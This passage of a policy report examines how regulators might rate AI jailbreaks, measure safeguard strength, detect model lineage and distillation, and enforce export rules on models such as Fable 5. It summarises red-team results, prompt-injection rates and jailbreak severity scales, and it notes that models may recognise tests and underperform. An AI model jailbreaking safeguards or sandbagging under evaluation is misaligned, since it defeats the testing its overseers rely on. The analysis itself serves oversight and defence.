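After the June restrictions, Anthropic ran part of this comparison on the findings in the Amazon report. According to the company, many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. They were these three, GPT-5.4, and the older or smaller Claude models Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

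If the account is accurate, the outputs in the report showed little or no marginal capability. An American license requirement on Fable 5 could not have stopped a Chinese user from getting the same demonstration from Kimi. The new classifier may not stop many people from getting it either, because Fable 5 sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which is on Anthropic's list. However, Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards.

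A test that every model passes cannot separate strong models from weak ones. Because Haiku 4.5 could produce the demonstration, the task was too easy to show whether the jailbreak would release abilities that only Mythos 5 has. Finding out would require using the same technique on harder code and checking whether Fable 5 could then do things the other models could not. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, which could be right, but the eight successful reproductions do not prove it.

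Anthropic's post also omits details that another laboratory would need to repeat the work: the number of attempts per model, the prompts, and whether each model had to search the whole codebase or received the relevant file, the issue that the LessWrong post raised. A model that succeeds once in fifty attempts and one that succeeds every time both "could" find a flaw, but only the second is much of a substitute for Fable 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports the company's further claim that other public models could find similar issues without the bypass. If so, the task required no jailbreak on those models.

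No independent tester has published a check of these reproductions. Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, an Amazon spokesman said the company does not share details of such discussions. Commerce has not published the evaluations of other models that Members of Congress (2026) requested in June. CAISI, the department's AI testing center, examined Fable 5's safeguards, but its favourable verdict is known only from Anthropic and is not evidence of what Kimi or GPT-5.5 can do.

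Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but a false claim would have been risky because it named the models, and Amazon and the government both had the original report and could have rerun the test. The reproductions are decent evidence that this finding was minor, but much weaker evidence about the technique behind it.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes a more reliable procedure. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. They would then rate the severity and match the response to it, from repairing a classifier to requiring identity checks or, in the worst cases, ending public access. Testing variants would address the main gap in the Amazon comparison by showing what else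 the technique could do.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic proposed four criteria for judging a jailbreak when it announced the end of the restrictions on June 30. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Breadth is the number of harmful tasks on which the same technique works. Ease of weaponization depends on how much effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

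The company's draft scale, published a few days later, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The rater scores each criterion and adds the scores. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0. Otherwise the sum sets a minimum level, which the rater may raise, for example when no repair is likely soon. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives Anthropic's examples of the two extremes. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a well-known database attack, taken from common tutorials, rates CJS-0.

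A jailbreak's rating depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before anyone knew of it would have helped an attacker greatly, but the same output is no help today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

By Anthropic's own account, the jailbreak in Amazon's findings added no capability and would rate CJS-0. Anthropic proposed this scale just after losing 18 days of sales over that jailbreak, but the zero-gain rule is still sensible, and CNAS independently suggested judging what a jailbreak unlocks against what is already available. CNAS would also rate how long a task the jailbreak keeps working through, which Anthropic's criteria leave out. A jailbreak that lasts through a long series of steps is more useful to an attacker than one that gets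 a single forbidden answer, and Fable 5's outside testers found that kind much harder to achieve.

#### The Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum took up the idea and released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework by early November. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* in Tom's Hardware, the framework scores four factors from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Raters add the results to reach a final rating between low and critical, but capability gain limits how much the other scores can change that rating.

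| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look the technique up |

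Anthropic gives its highest capability score to outputs that match the level of a human expert or greatly speed up experts' work, if misuse would have severe consequences. The Forum bases its highest score on a comparison between the jailbroken model and the same model without safeguards. A partial jailbreak of a very strong model could therefore get the top score from Anthropic and a middling one from the Forum. The Forum's scale is closer to what a regulator needs for a derived model, because it compares the model with available alternatives at the low end and with the underlying capability at the high end.

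Suppose a tester finds a way of phrasing requests that makes a guarded model write working browser exploits. With this technique, the guarded model succeeds about half as often as the unguarded version, and no other available model succeeds nearly as often. The technique works for several browsers but not for other kinds of attack, and a skilled user has to correct the model a few times. The tester needed three days and an ordinary account to find the technique, and has told only the developer.

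A reasonable score would be 2 for capability gain and 1 for each of the other factors, although a second rater might disagree by a point. That gives 3 for severity and 2 for likelihood, for a total of 5 out of 12. If someone then posts the technique online, ease of discovery rises to 3 and the total to 7, even though the model has not changed. If an open-weight model with the same ability comes out a month later, the capability gain falls to 0 and the finding drops to the bottom of the scale.

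According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum expects companies to use their ordinary policies and security ratings to deal with flaws that score zero. The Forum also advises against relying on the framework yet. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Forum plans to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until December 21, 2026. Both frameworks concern cyberattacks, so neither would help rate a jailbreak that released instructions for a biological weapon.

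### What a run of failed attacks proves

Testers often report that a model resisted every attack they tried. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If none of 300 representative attempts succeeds, the result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 1 percent. For n attempts with no successes, the upper limit is roughly 3 ÷ n.

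A 1 percent upper bound on the success rate is less reassuring than it seems, because an attacker with a 1 percent chance on each independent try has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries (see the previous section). To be 95 percent confident that 100 tries have less than a 5 percent chance of producing any success, a tester would need to run about 5,800 attempts and see none succeed.

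These calculations assume that test attempts are representative of real ones and that attempts are independent, but neither is true of real attacks. Attackers choose their methods, and good ones choose much better than chance. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks on each model, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks (1.8 percent) and 231 of the expert-guided attacks (about 46 percent) were universal jailbreaks. On Grok 4.5, the rates were about 6 percent and 77 percent. A prediction based only on the random results for Gemini would have underestimated the experts' success rate by a factor of 25.

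Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood both sets of attacks. None of the 1,000 random attacks on Fable 5 succeeded, which gives an upper bound of about 0.3 percent on the success rate. This bound applies only to attacks assembled in the same way from the same 60 or so published techniques. It does not cover new techniques, or an attack that works on 70 percent of requests, which is too low a share to count as a success under FAR.AI's definition.

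Jailbreak attempts are not independent, because their outcomes share causes, such as the technique used. If 1 percent of techniques worked every time and the rest never did, someone who repeated one technique 100 times would still have only a 1 percent chance of success. Someone who tried 100 different techniques would have about a 63 percent chance of finding one that works, and could then use it on every later request. Real attackers also improve their chances by learning from each refusal, but the developer may end their attempts by closing their accounts.

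A published success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan reports both in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026. In tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was compromised 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. If the attacks were independent, that would be about 0.16 percent per attack. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which is a reason not to assume that every attempt has the same chance of success.

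For an export rule, the cost of finding a jailbreak may be a better measure than a success rate. A regulator can compare it with what a determined user could spend, and it reflects the advantage of choosing attacks well. But FAR.AI's figure for Fable 5, more than $14,200, is only a lower limit, and an intelligence service could easily afford that amount.

### CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

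CAISI is the obvious body to run the comparison in the United States. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had a similar advisory role under ECCN 4E091. CAISI is separate from BIS, which grants or refuses licenses, but both belong to the Commerce Department. When Commerce wants to defend a restriction it has already imposed, outsiders may find it hard to judge CAISI's independence unless CAISI publishes its methods and results.

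The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no part in American licensing, tests both the underlying capability and the safeguards of models, with their developers' cooperation. Its tests of attacks on simulated company networks used early versions of Mythos 5, without the classifiers that Fable 5 has, so the results come close to measuring capability with safeguards off. The institute has also tried to break the safeguards of several models, including Fable 5. CNAS reports that in April 2026 it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

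The institute's two kinds of result come from different tasks, so subtracting one from the other would not show how much the classifiers block. To measure that, the institute would have to test Fable 5 on the same simulated networks as Mythos 5, with the classifiers running and time for testers to look for jailbreaks. It would also need more runs. Mythos 5 took over one of the networks in six out of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 26 to 88 percent. If Fable 5 had succeeded in three out of ten, the difference could easily have been luck, because two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

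An export restriction can hinder such tests. The EAR count foreign governments as foreign persons, so the June 12 letter would on its face have barred the British institute from continuing to test Fable 5 without a license, just when an outside opinion would have been most useful. A future letter could exempt named government testers, much as the June 26 letter exempted listed companies.

### When the test gives the wrong answer

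Testers can underestimate a model by prompting it badly, giving it poor tools or stopping too soon. If they attack the safeguarded model weakly, its safeguards look better than they are, and if they test the model without safeguards poorly, they miss dangerous abilities. Underestimating the alternative models has the opposite effect, because it exaggerates what the derived model adds. The developer knows its own model best, so it may get much more out of it than out of a competitor's, even when it is trying to be fair.

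Recent models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, because laboratory tasks often look artificial. If a model then refuses more often or does worse than it could, testers will overrate its safeguards or underrate its ability. Fine-tuning can change this behaviour, so a derived model that scores lower than its base may be just as capable but respond differently to tests. Testers can use more realistic tasks, or train the model to do its best and see whether its score rises sharply.

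Results also go out of date at different speeds. A demonstrated ability remains a lower bound on what a model can do for as long as the weights stay the same, because better tools and training can only add to what people get out of them. A safeguard result can become outdated as soon as the developer changes the safeguard. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's cyber classifier within weeks of release and later changed which requests it meant to block, so tests from early June no longer apply to the service customers use. Marginal capability can fall without any change to the model, as soon as someone publishes the weights of a competitor that can do the same task.

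A regulator relying on such a test would therefore need to record the date, the alternatives tested, and the exact versions of the model and its safeguards. It could require a new safeguard test after any significant change to the classifiers, and a new comparison with the alternatives at fixed intervals or after a major open-weight release. Testers could reuse earlier measurements of the weights with safeguards off, but would need to repeat them when better fine-tuning methods appeared.

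## Showing that one model was built from another

The comparison in the previous section works only if the tester knows which model is the base. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a start-up that downloads another company's model, fine-tunes it and claims to have trained its own from scratch. If an export rule controlled every model made from a controlled base, a company that wanted to avoid the license requirement would have reason to make the same claim.

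No US export rule currently makes a model's lineage decisive. South Korea, however, reportedly cut the internet company Naver from its national AI model programme for relying on pre-trained components that were not independent, according to National Law Review. How much an examiner can prove about lineage depends mainly on whether they have the developer's records, the weights of both models, or only the suspect model's answers.

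### Training records and declarations

A developer that trained a model from scratch should have the random starting weights, the checkpoints saved during training, the order of the training data and the computing bills. An examiner could rerun a short stretch of training from one checkpoint and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. A company that secretly started from someone else's weights would have no genuine early checkpoints, and forging convincing ones might take a lot of computing.

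A declaration without such records is much weaker. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta's terms require products that use Llama 3 models to display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3". But a company willing to break the terms can leave the words out. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) cites reports that some supposedly independent models were probably fine-tuned from existing ones. No one can measure how often records are wrong, so they are most useful for clearing an honest developer or supporting a statistical test.

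### Comparing the weights

The evidence can be very strong if the examiner has both sets of weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether two models started from separate random weights. Each layer of a typical language model contains thousands of hidden units, and their order is arbitrary because swapping two units, along with their connections, changes none of the model's answers. If two models had separate random starts, similar units would therefore be in the same positions only by chance. Fine-tuning adjusts the units without moving them, so a fine-tuned model's units stay in the same positions as in its base model.

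The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units have the same positions:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

where h is the number of units in the layer and d is the difference in position within each pair. If every unit pairs with the one in the same position, ρ is 1. For independent models it is close to 0. The test converts ρ into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good between independent models, and combines the p-values from all the layers.

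Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 public models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. They found all 69 related pairs, with extremely small p-values. One of the models was a version of Llama 2 trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

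The examiner sets the false-positive rate by choosing a p-value threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, the test should wrongly link about one independent pair in a million. This holds as long as at least one of the two developers trained their model in the usual way, so the base model's developer does not have to trust the suspect. Similar training data does not cause false matches. When the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starts, the test did not link them.

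Someone who copies a model can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which uses two sets of weights that feed the same units. Any shuffle that preserves the model's answers should move both sets in the same way, so the test pairs the units once with each set and checks whether the two pairings agree. It still linked the models after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. It also works on pruned models, which are made by removing parts of a larger model. For example, it identified which layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model Meta had used to start a 3-billion-weight one. The test has no mathematical guarantee on its false-positive rate, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs looked much as they would if it had one.

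Quantization should be an easier case than pruning, because rounding the weights leaves the units in place and nearly unchanged.

#### Parents, siblings and merges

A positive result shows that two models have a common origin, but not which came first. If a controlled closed model and a suspect model were both fine-tuned from the same open-weight Qwen model, the test would link them even if the suspect's maker had never had the controlled weights. An examiner would also have to compare both with published models, and even then might not be able to tell whether the suspect was built from the controlled model or only shares its base.

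*Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses signatures in the weights to distinguish models with independent origins, models from the same series and models with a shared base. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses the changes that each stage of fine-tuning makes to try to identify the parent model without the owner's help. Confusing the parent with the derived model would be a serious mistake in an enforcement case, because it could make the company whose model was copied look like the copier.

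A merged model has several parents, so a test that reports only the closest match will miss some of them. *FNF* (2026) compares patterns of activity inside models and traced a Japanese model, merged from three others, back to its origin. The method in *Provable Model Provenance Set*, tested on 455 models from Hugging Face, returns a set of related models. The examiner chooses the probability that this set contains every true relative. The set can also include unrelated models, so a company could be innocent even if its model is in the set.

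### Working from answers alone

An examiner usually cannot get the weights of a model that a foreign company offers only as a hosted service. The simplest alternative is to send the same prompts to the suspect model and its possible base and see how often their answers match. Nikolić and colleagues use short random prompts with no obvious continuation and compare only the first token of each answer. They also compare the suspect with control models, which are similar to the base but unrelated to the suspect. They count the suspect as derived only if it matches the base significantly more often than it matches every control.

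Suppose the suspect agrees with the base on 55 percent of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 48 percent. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 1,000 tests, so the examiner would conclude that the suspect was derived from the base.

Nikolić and colleagues tested this on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of its positive findings were correct. When they used more prompts, the test found more derivatives but also made more mistakes, because it began to pick up slight similarities between unrelated models. With poor controls, such as only four chosen at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10 percent of positive findings were correct.

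The researchers assumed that the suspect's maker was not trying to evade the test. A company facing an export penalty might well try, for example by training its model to answer short random prompts differently. Heavy fine-tuning can have the same effect unintentionally. Zhu and colleagues found that a coding model made from Llama 2 differed more from Llama 2 in its predictions than two unrelated models did. Agreement between answers is therefore useful for choosing which models to investigate, but it is weak evidence against a company on its own.

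#### Memory of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues developed a much stronger test that also works on answers. Language models tend to memorize text from late in training better than text from early on. The base model's developer samples the model's training examples and measures the likelihood that the suspect model assigns to each one. If the suspect derives from the base, examples from later in the base's training should tend to get higher likelihoods. Most developers shuffle their training data, so an independent model should show no such pattern, even if its developer used exactly the same documents.

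The researchers tested 12 fine-tunes of the OLMo models and 29 of the Pythia models, two families whose developers have published their training data. The sample included models made by averaging several fine-tunes. In all but six cases the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or less, meaning that an independent model would give such a result at most once in 100 million tests. The test failed most clearly on three small models whose quality fine-tuning had badly damaged. In a separate check, the researchers could still detect the order of OLMo's first pass through its data after another 544 billion tokens of training.

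The same test revealed an apparent mistake in a developer's records. One Pythia model was supposed to have been trained on data with duplicates removed, but what it had memorized matched the order of the data with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

The test is hard to use mainly because it needs the base model's training data in its original order, which companies rarely disclose. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing the order of only a subset, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that an outside examiner can check the result. If the suspect model's service returns only text, the examiner can still estimate the likelihoods. If the examiner can't query the suspect model and has only existing text from it, one version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred, but it requires retraining copies of the base model. In small experiments, that version could no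 longer detect the link once the suspect model's maker had fine-tuned it on about 1 percent as much data as the original training run used.

#### Planted fingerprints and watermarks

A developer can also plant a fingerprint before releasing a model by training it to give a secret response to a secret prompt. The developer can later send that prompt to a suspected copy. If the response is long and random, an unrelated model is very unlikely to produce it by accident. But the developer has to alter the model in advance, and further training may weaken the fingerprint. Proving the match in public also reveals the secret, so other copiers can use training to remove the fingerprint.

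A watermark instead marks the text a model generates. Before the model picks each token, the service uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and the rest, then slightly favours green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, 1,000 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 500 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 16. A count of 600 would be more than six standard deviations above the average and very hard to explain by chance.

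Watermarks are poor evidence that someone copied weights. Whoever holds the weights can generate text without the watermarking step, and further fine-tuning often removes a watermark that a model has learned to produce by itself. Watermarks are more promising as evidence of distillation, because the copier trains directly on the watermarked text.

### Evidence of distillation

A distilled model contains none of its teacher's weights, so Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent. Similar answers do not prove that one model was distilled from the other, since both may have learned from the same websites, including sites where people post chatbot answers.

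*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) adapts watermarks to detect whether a student model was trained on another model's answers. The developer does not know what the student model will be, so it uses a stand-in model to work out which token choices would most increase the student's tendency to produce green tokens after training. It favours those choices in its model's answers, and can later query a suspect model and count the green tokens. The paper reports reliable detection, though a copier might weaken the mark by rewording the answers before training on them.

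Even a clear mark would show only that a model had learned from the developer's outputs, not who had collected them. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. A model trained on those logs could carry the mark even if the buyer had never prompted the service.

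#### What US developers alleged

The public accusations of 2026 concern how companies used American services, and the published evidence is mostly about accounts. In a February 12 letter to a House committee, OpenAI said that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and that Chinese firms were using third-party routers to get around its access restrictions. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter.

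Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of sending Claude more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods and request data traced to particular researchers |
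| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, infrastructure and timing that fit the company's product plans |

Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If the records are accurate, they are good evidence of who sent the queries and of an organised effort to collect training data. But Anthropic published only a summary of the records, and no test of the resulting models. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox News that the gains were "substantial", although the company could not precisely quantify them (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*).

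The volumes are also small compared with a full training run. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges had contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 26 billion, less than 0.2 percent of a run on 15 trillion tokens. That is far below the ten percent threshold in ECCN 4E091's distillation note, but a tiny share can still improve a model greatly, as it did for the small models distilled from R1.

#### The September advisory and the replies

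In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which accuses the three companies that Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They advise American developers to look for suspicious usage, share what they find and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers.

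The advisory links specific teacher models to specific student models, but some of its dates are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but GPT-5 would still fall outside the stated period.

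They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was publicly available for about three days in June and again from July 1, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. About 18 days of public access is enough for some late fine-tuning but not for much of a large model's training. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the advisory lists the source models and the skills taken from them but doesn't include the supporting records.

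DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News by publication. The Chinese government rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI, Tom's Hardware reports. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told the Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

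Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found researchers openly describing how they used American models' answers. This is better evidence that the practice is common than that any particular accusation is true. Tom's Hardware cites a report that an American company, Thinking Machines, also used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, among others, to generate early training data.

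Khaleej Times notes that distillation is not illegal in itself. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote in July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" where distillation amounted to theft. (The Entity List names foreign parties that need a license to receive specified US items.) Such measures would punish companies for their conduct, so the government would not have to decide whether their models were derived from American ones or whether answering their prompts had been an export.

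### False matches in a large group

Suppose BIS screens 1,000 models, 20 of which derive from a controlled base. Its test detects 90 percent of the derivatives and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other models.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True derivatives | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other models | About 10 | About 970 | 980 |

The test flags about 28 models, and about 10 of them are innocent. The chance that a flagged model is a true derivative is

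18 ÷ (18 + 9.8) ≈ 65%

even though the test is wrong about only 1 percent of innocent models. There are so many of those that their few false matches add up.

For the same reason, a test can look more reliable on a benchmark than it would be in practice. In the larger of Nikolić and colleagues' two collections, 383 of the 531 models, or 72 percent, were derivatives. At that share, more than 99 percent of the flags from the test in the example would be correct. The researchers reported that 90 to 95 percent of their own test's flags were correct, and that figure would also fall if derivatives were rare.

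A second test with the same error rates would leave about 16 true derivatives and, on average, 0.1 independent models, but only if the two tests' errors were unrelated. Two tests that compare answers would probably both wrongly flag an independent model trained on similar data. A second test based on the weights or the training order would be better. At a threshold of 10⁻⁸, the training-order test would flag, on average, about 0.00001 models out of the 980 independent ones.

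Other evidence can also change the starting odds. If leaked emails or access logs already indicated a 50 percent chance that a company had copied a model, a positive result from the test in the example would raise that chance to about 99 percent.

### How much proof a denial or a penalty needs

BIS can refuse a license without proving a model's lineage, because the EAR set no general standard of proof for license decisions. The applicant usually has the records that would settle the matter, so a flag with a 65 percent chance of being right is a good reason to ask for early checkpoints and the order of the training data. Refusing the license on that flag alone would be hard to justify, because about a third of the refused companies would be innocent. To add a company to the Entity List, BIS and the other agencies involved need reasonable cause, supported by specific facts, to believe that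 the company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or is likely to.

Penalties require more evidence. In an administrative case, BIS has to show that a violation is more likely than not. If BIS applied that standard literally, a 65 percent probability would be enough for all 28 flagged models, and it would penalise ten innocent companies. A fair case should therefore include evidence about the particular company, such as how it got the weights, together with a weight or training-order test with a very small p-value. Someone other than the base model's developer should run the test, with the threshold fixed in advance, and should rule out a shared published ancestor. BIS would still have to prove an unlicensed export or another act the rules forbid, because making a derived model is not a violation in itself.

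A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully. Suppose a small company downloads a model and fine-tunes it for a foreign customer, relying on the uploader's false claim to have trained it from scratch. A weight test might prove beyond serious doubt that the model came from stolen weights, but it would not show that the company knew this.

Distillation would be harder to prove under a rule that depended on how much of a model's training came from another model. Access logs can show how many answers a company collected, and a watermark can show that some of those answers influenced the company's model. Neither measures the answers' share of the training, so BIS would need the company's records or an insider's testimony.

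## Enforcing different rules for different versions

A lineage test helps BIS after someone has copied or exported a model without permission. Preventing that is mostly the developer's job. A developer that sells one version of a model widely and restricts another has to know who uses each one and stop people, passwords and weights from crossing between them.

### What the developer has to build

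To obey a rule about foreign persons, a company needs to know each user's citizenship or immigration status, which most online services never collect. An IP address shows only roughly where someone is. A check based on location would admit a Canadian citizen working in San Jose and shut out an American in Toronto. Identity documents are better because a US passport proves citizenship. But a foreign passport doesn't prove that its holder is a foreign person, because many US permanent residents carry one and they don't count as foreign persons.

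Business customers are harder to check. If a law firm buys 500 accounts, the developer knows the firm but not necessarily the lawyers. If a software company connects its own product to the model, requests from thousands of people the developer never deals with may all arrive under a single API key. The developer then has to require the customer, by contract, to check its own users.

Anthropic shut out every user after the June 12 letter because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A real-time check requires the developer to inspect documents when someone opens an account and record the result, which the service then looks up at each login. A company cannot start when the letter arrives and check millions of people in 90 minutes, but one that already had these records could have kept its verified American users online and suspended the rest.

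Checking everyone in advance is expensive. Suppose a service has ten million users, each check costs $1, and 1 percent of honest users fail because of a blurred photograph or an expired document. The company spends $10 million and locks out 100,000 legitimate customers. It still can't tell whether the person using an account is the one who opened it.

Some developers had partial checks before June. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required some organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before using certain models through its API. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by companies in China and other places it does not serve. Neither measure establishes whether a user is a foreign person under the EAR. The safeguards Anthropic announced on June 30 concerned jailbreaks: the new classifier, a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks,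 and a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic did not mention a new nationality check in its post, and there was no immediate need for one after the license requirement ended.

#### Staff, weights and logs

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, so an employee who can copy the weights of the public version can copy those of the restricted one. Anthropic has to protect the shared weights as carefully as the restricted version requires, and tightly limit who can switch off the classifiers for an account. Requiring two people to approve each such change would make it harder for a single employee to give an outsider access to the restricted version.

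If the weights themselves need a license, the developer may also have to deny some foreign employees access to them, and it has to be careful how it asks about nationality. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export-compliance checks discriminated against non-citizens.

Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up about a terabyte. If the developer's network limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying the file takes about 11.6 days, which gives the security team time to notice. A thief who first quantizes the model to 4 bits needs half as long, so alarms should respond to unusual volumes of data and not just to a file of the expected size. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing data.

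The developer also needs a log of which account used which version, which safeguards were running, and who approved any exception. The EAR generally require companies to keep export records for five years. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applies to the conversations themselves. A developer can delete the conversations and still keep the log, which may be enough to show that a partner's account was in use in two countries at once.

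### Lists, license conditions and notices

The table compares four designs that a government can use to back up these measures. Three apply to the model, and one applies to the chips that people use to alter it.

| Design | Main cost | Reach | Way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved recipients | Vetting each organisation | Only the names on the list | A listed organisation changes hands, loses its passwords or shares what it gets |
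| License conditions tied to named safeguards | Repeated testing and inspection | The license holder and its customers | Safeguards weaken between tests, or satisfy only the wording |
| Duty to notify | Investigating and reporting failures | Potentially everyone who modifies a model | Nobody notices the failure, or the company keeps quiet |
| Control of computing power | Customer checks by chip sellers and data centers | Large users of controlled chips abroad | Small jobs, scattered sites and other chips escape it |

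#### Approved recipients

With a list of approved organisations, the government vets each organisation once and leaves it to manage its own staff. Commerce used such a list to bring back Mythos 5 on June 26. BIS had already tried the idea with hardware. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let data centers in specified countries seek approval in advance, so that suppliers would not need a separate license for each shipment to them. BIS abolished the data center version in November 2026, but its general programme for validated end users remains, according to National Law Review (2026).

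This design suits a product with a hundred customers but is unworkable for one with millions. It also favours organisations that officials have heard of. A small hospital's security team may need Mythos 5 as much as a large bank's does, but is less likely to get onto the list.

#### Conditions tied to safeguards

BIS has used conditions of this kind for advanced chips going to China. Besides independent testing, its January 2026 policy (Federal Register, 2026) requires the recipient to screen its customers rigorously to prevent unauthorised remote access. A license for a hosted model could similarly require classifiers, a minimum data retention period and an outside test before any major change.

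It is hard to decide how precisely a license should name the safeguards. If a license had named the exact classifier that Fable 5 used on June 9, Anthropic would have violated it by installing a stricter one a few weeks later. A license that required only "appropriate safeguards" would allow almost anything. A better license would list the types of safeguard and set a result they must achieve, such as a minimum amount of effort needed to find a universal jailbreak.

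Someone would also have to check compliance. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. Such checks suit machines because an officer can visit them. To check a classifier, BIS would need testers with access to the service, and they would have to test again whenever the developer changed it.

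#### Notification

A duty to notify is the least disruptive of the four because it leaves the product on sale. Besides reporting significant jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to share its threat reports with the government before publishing them. A general rule could extend similar duties to other developers and to companies that modify their models.

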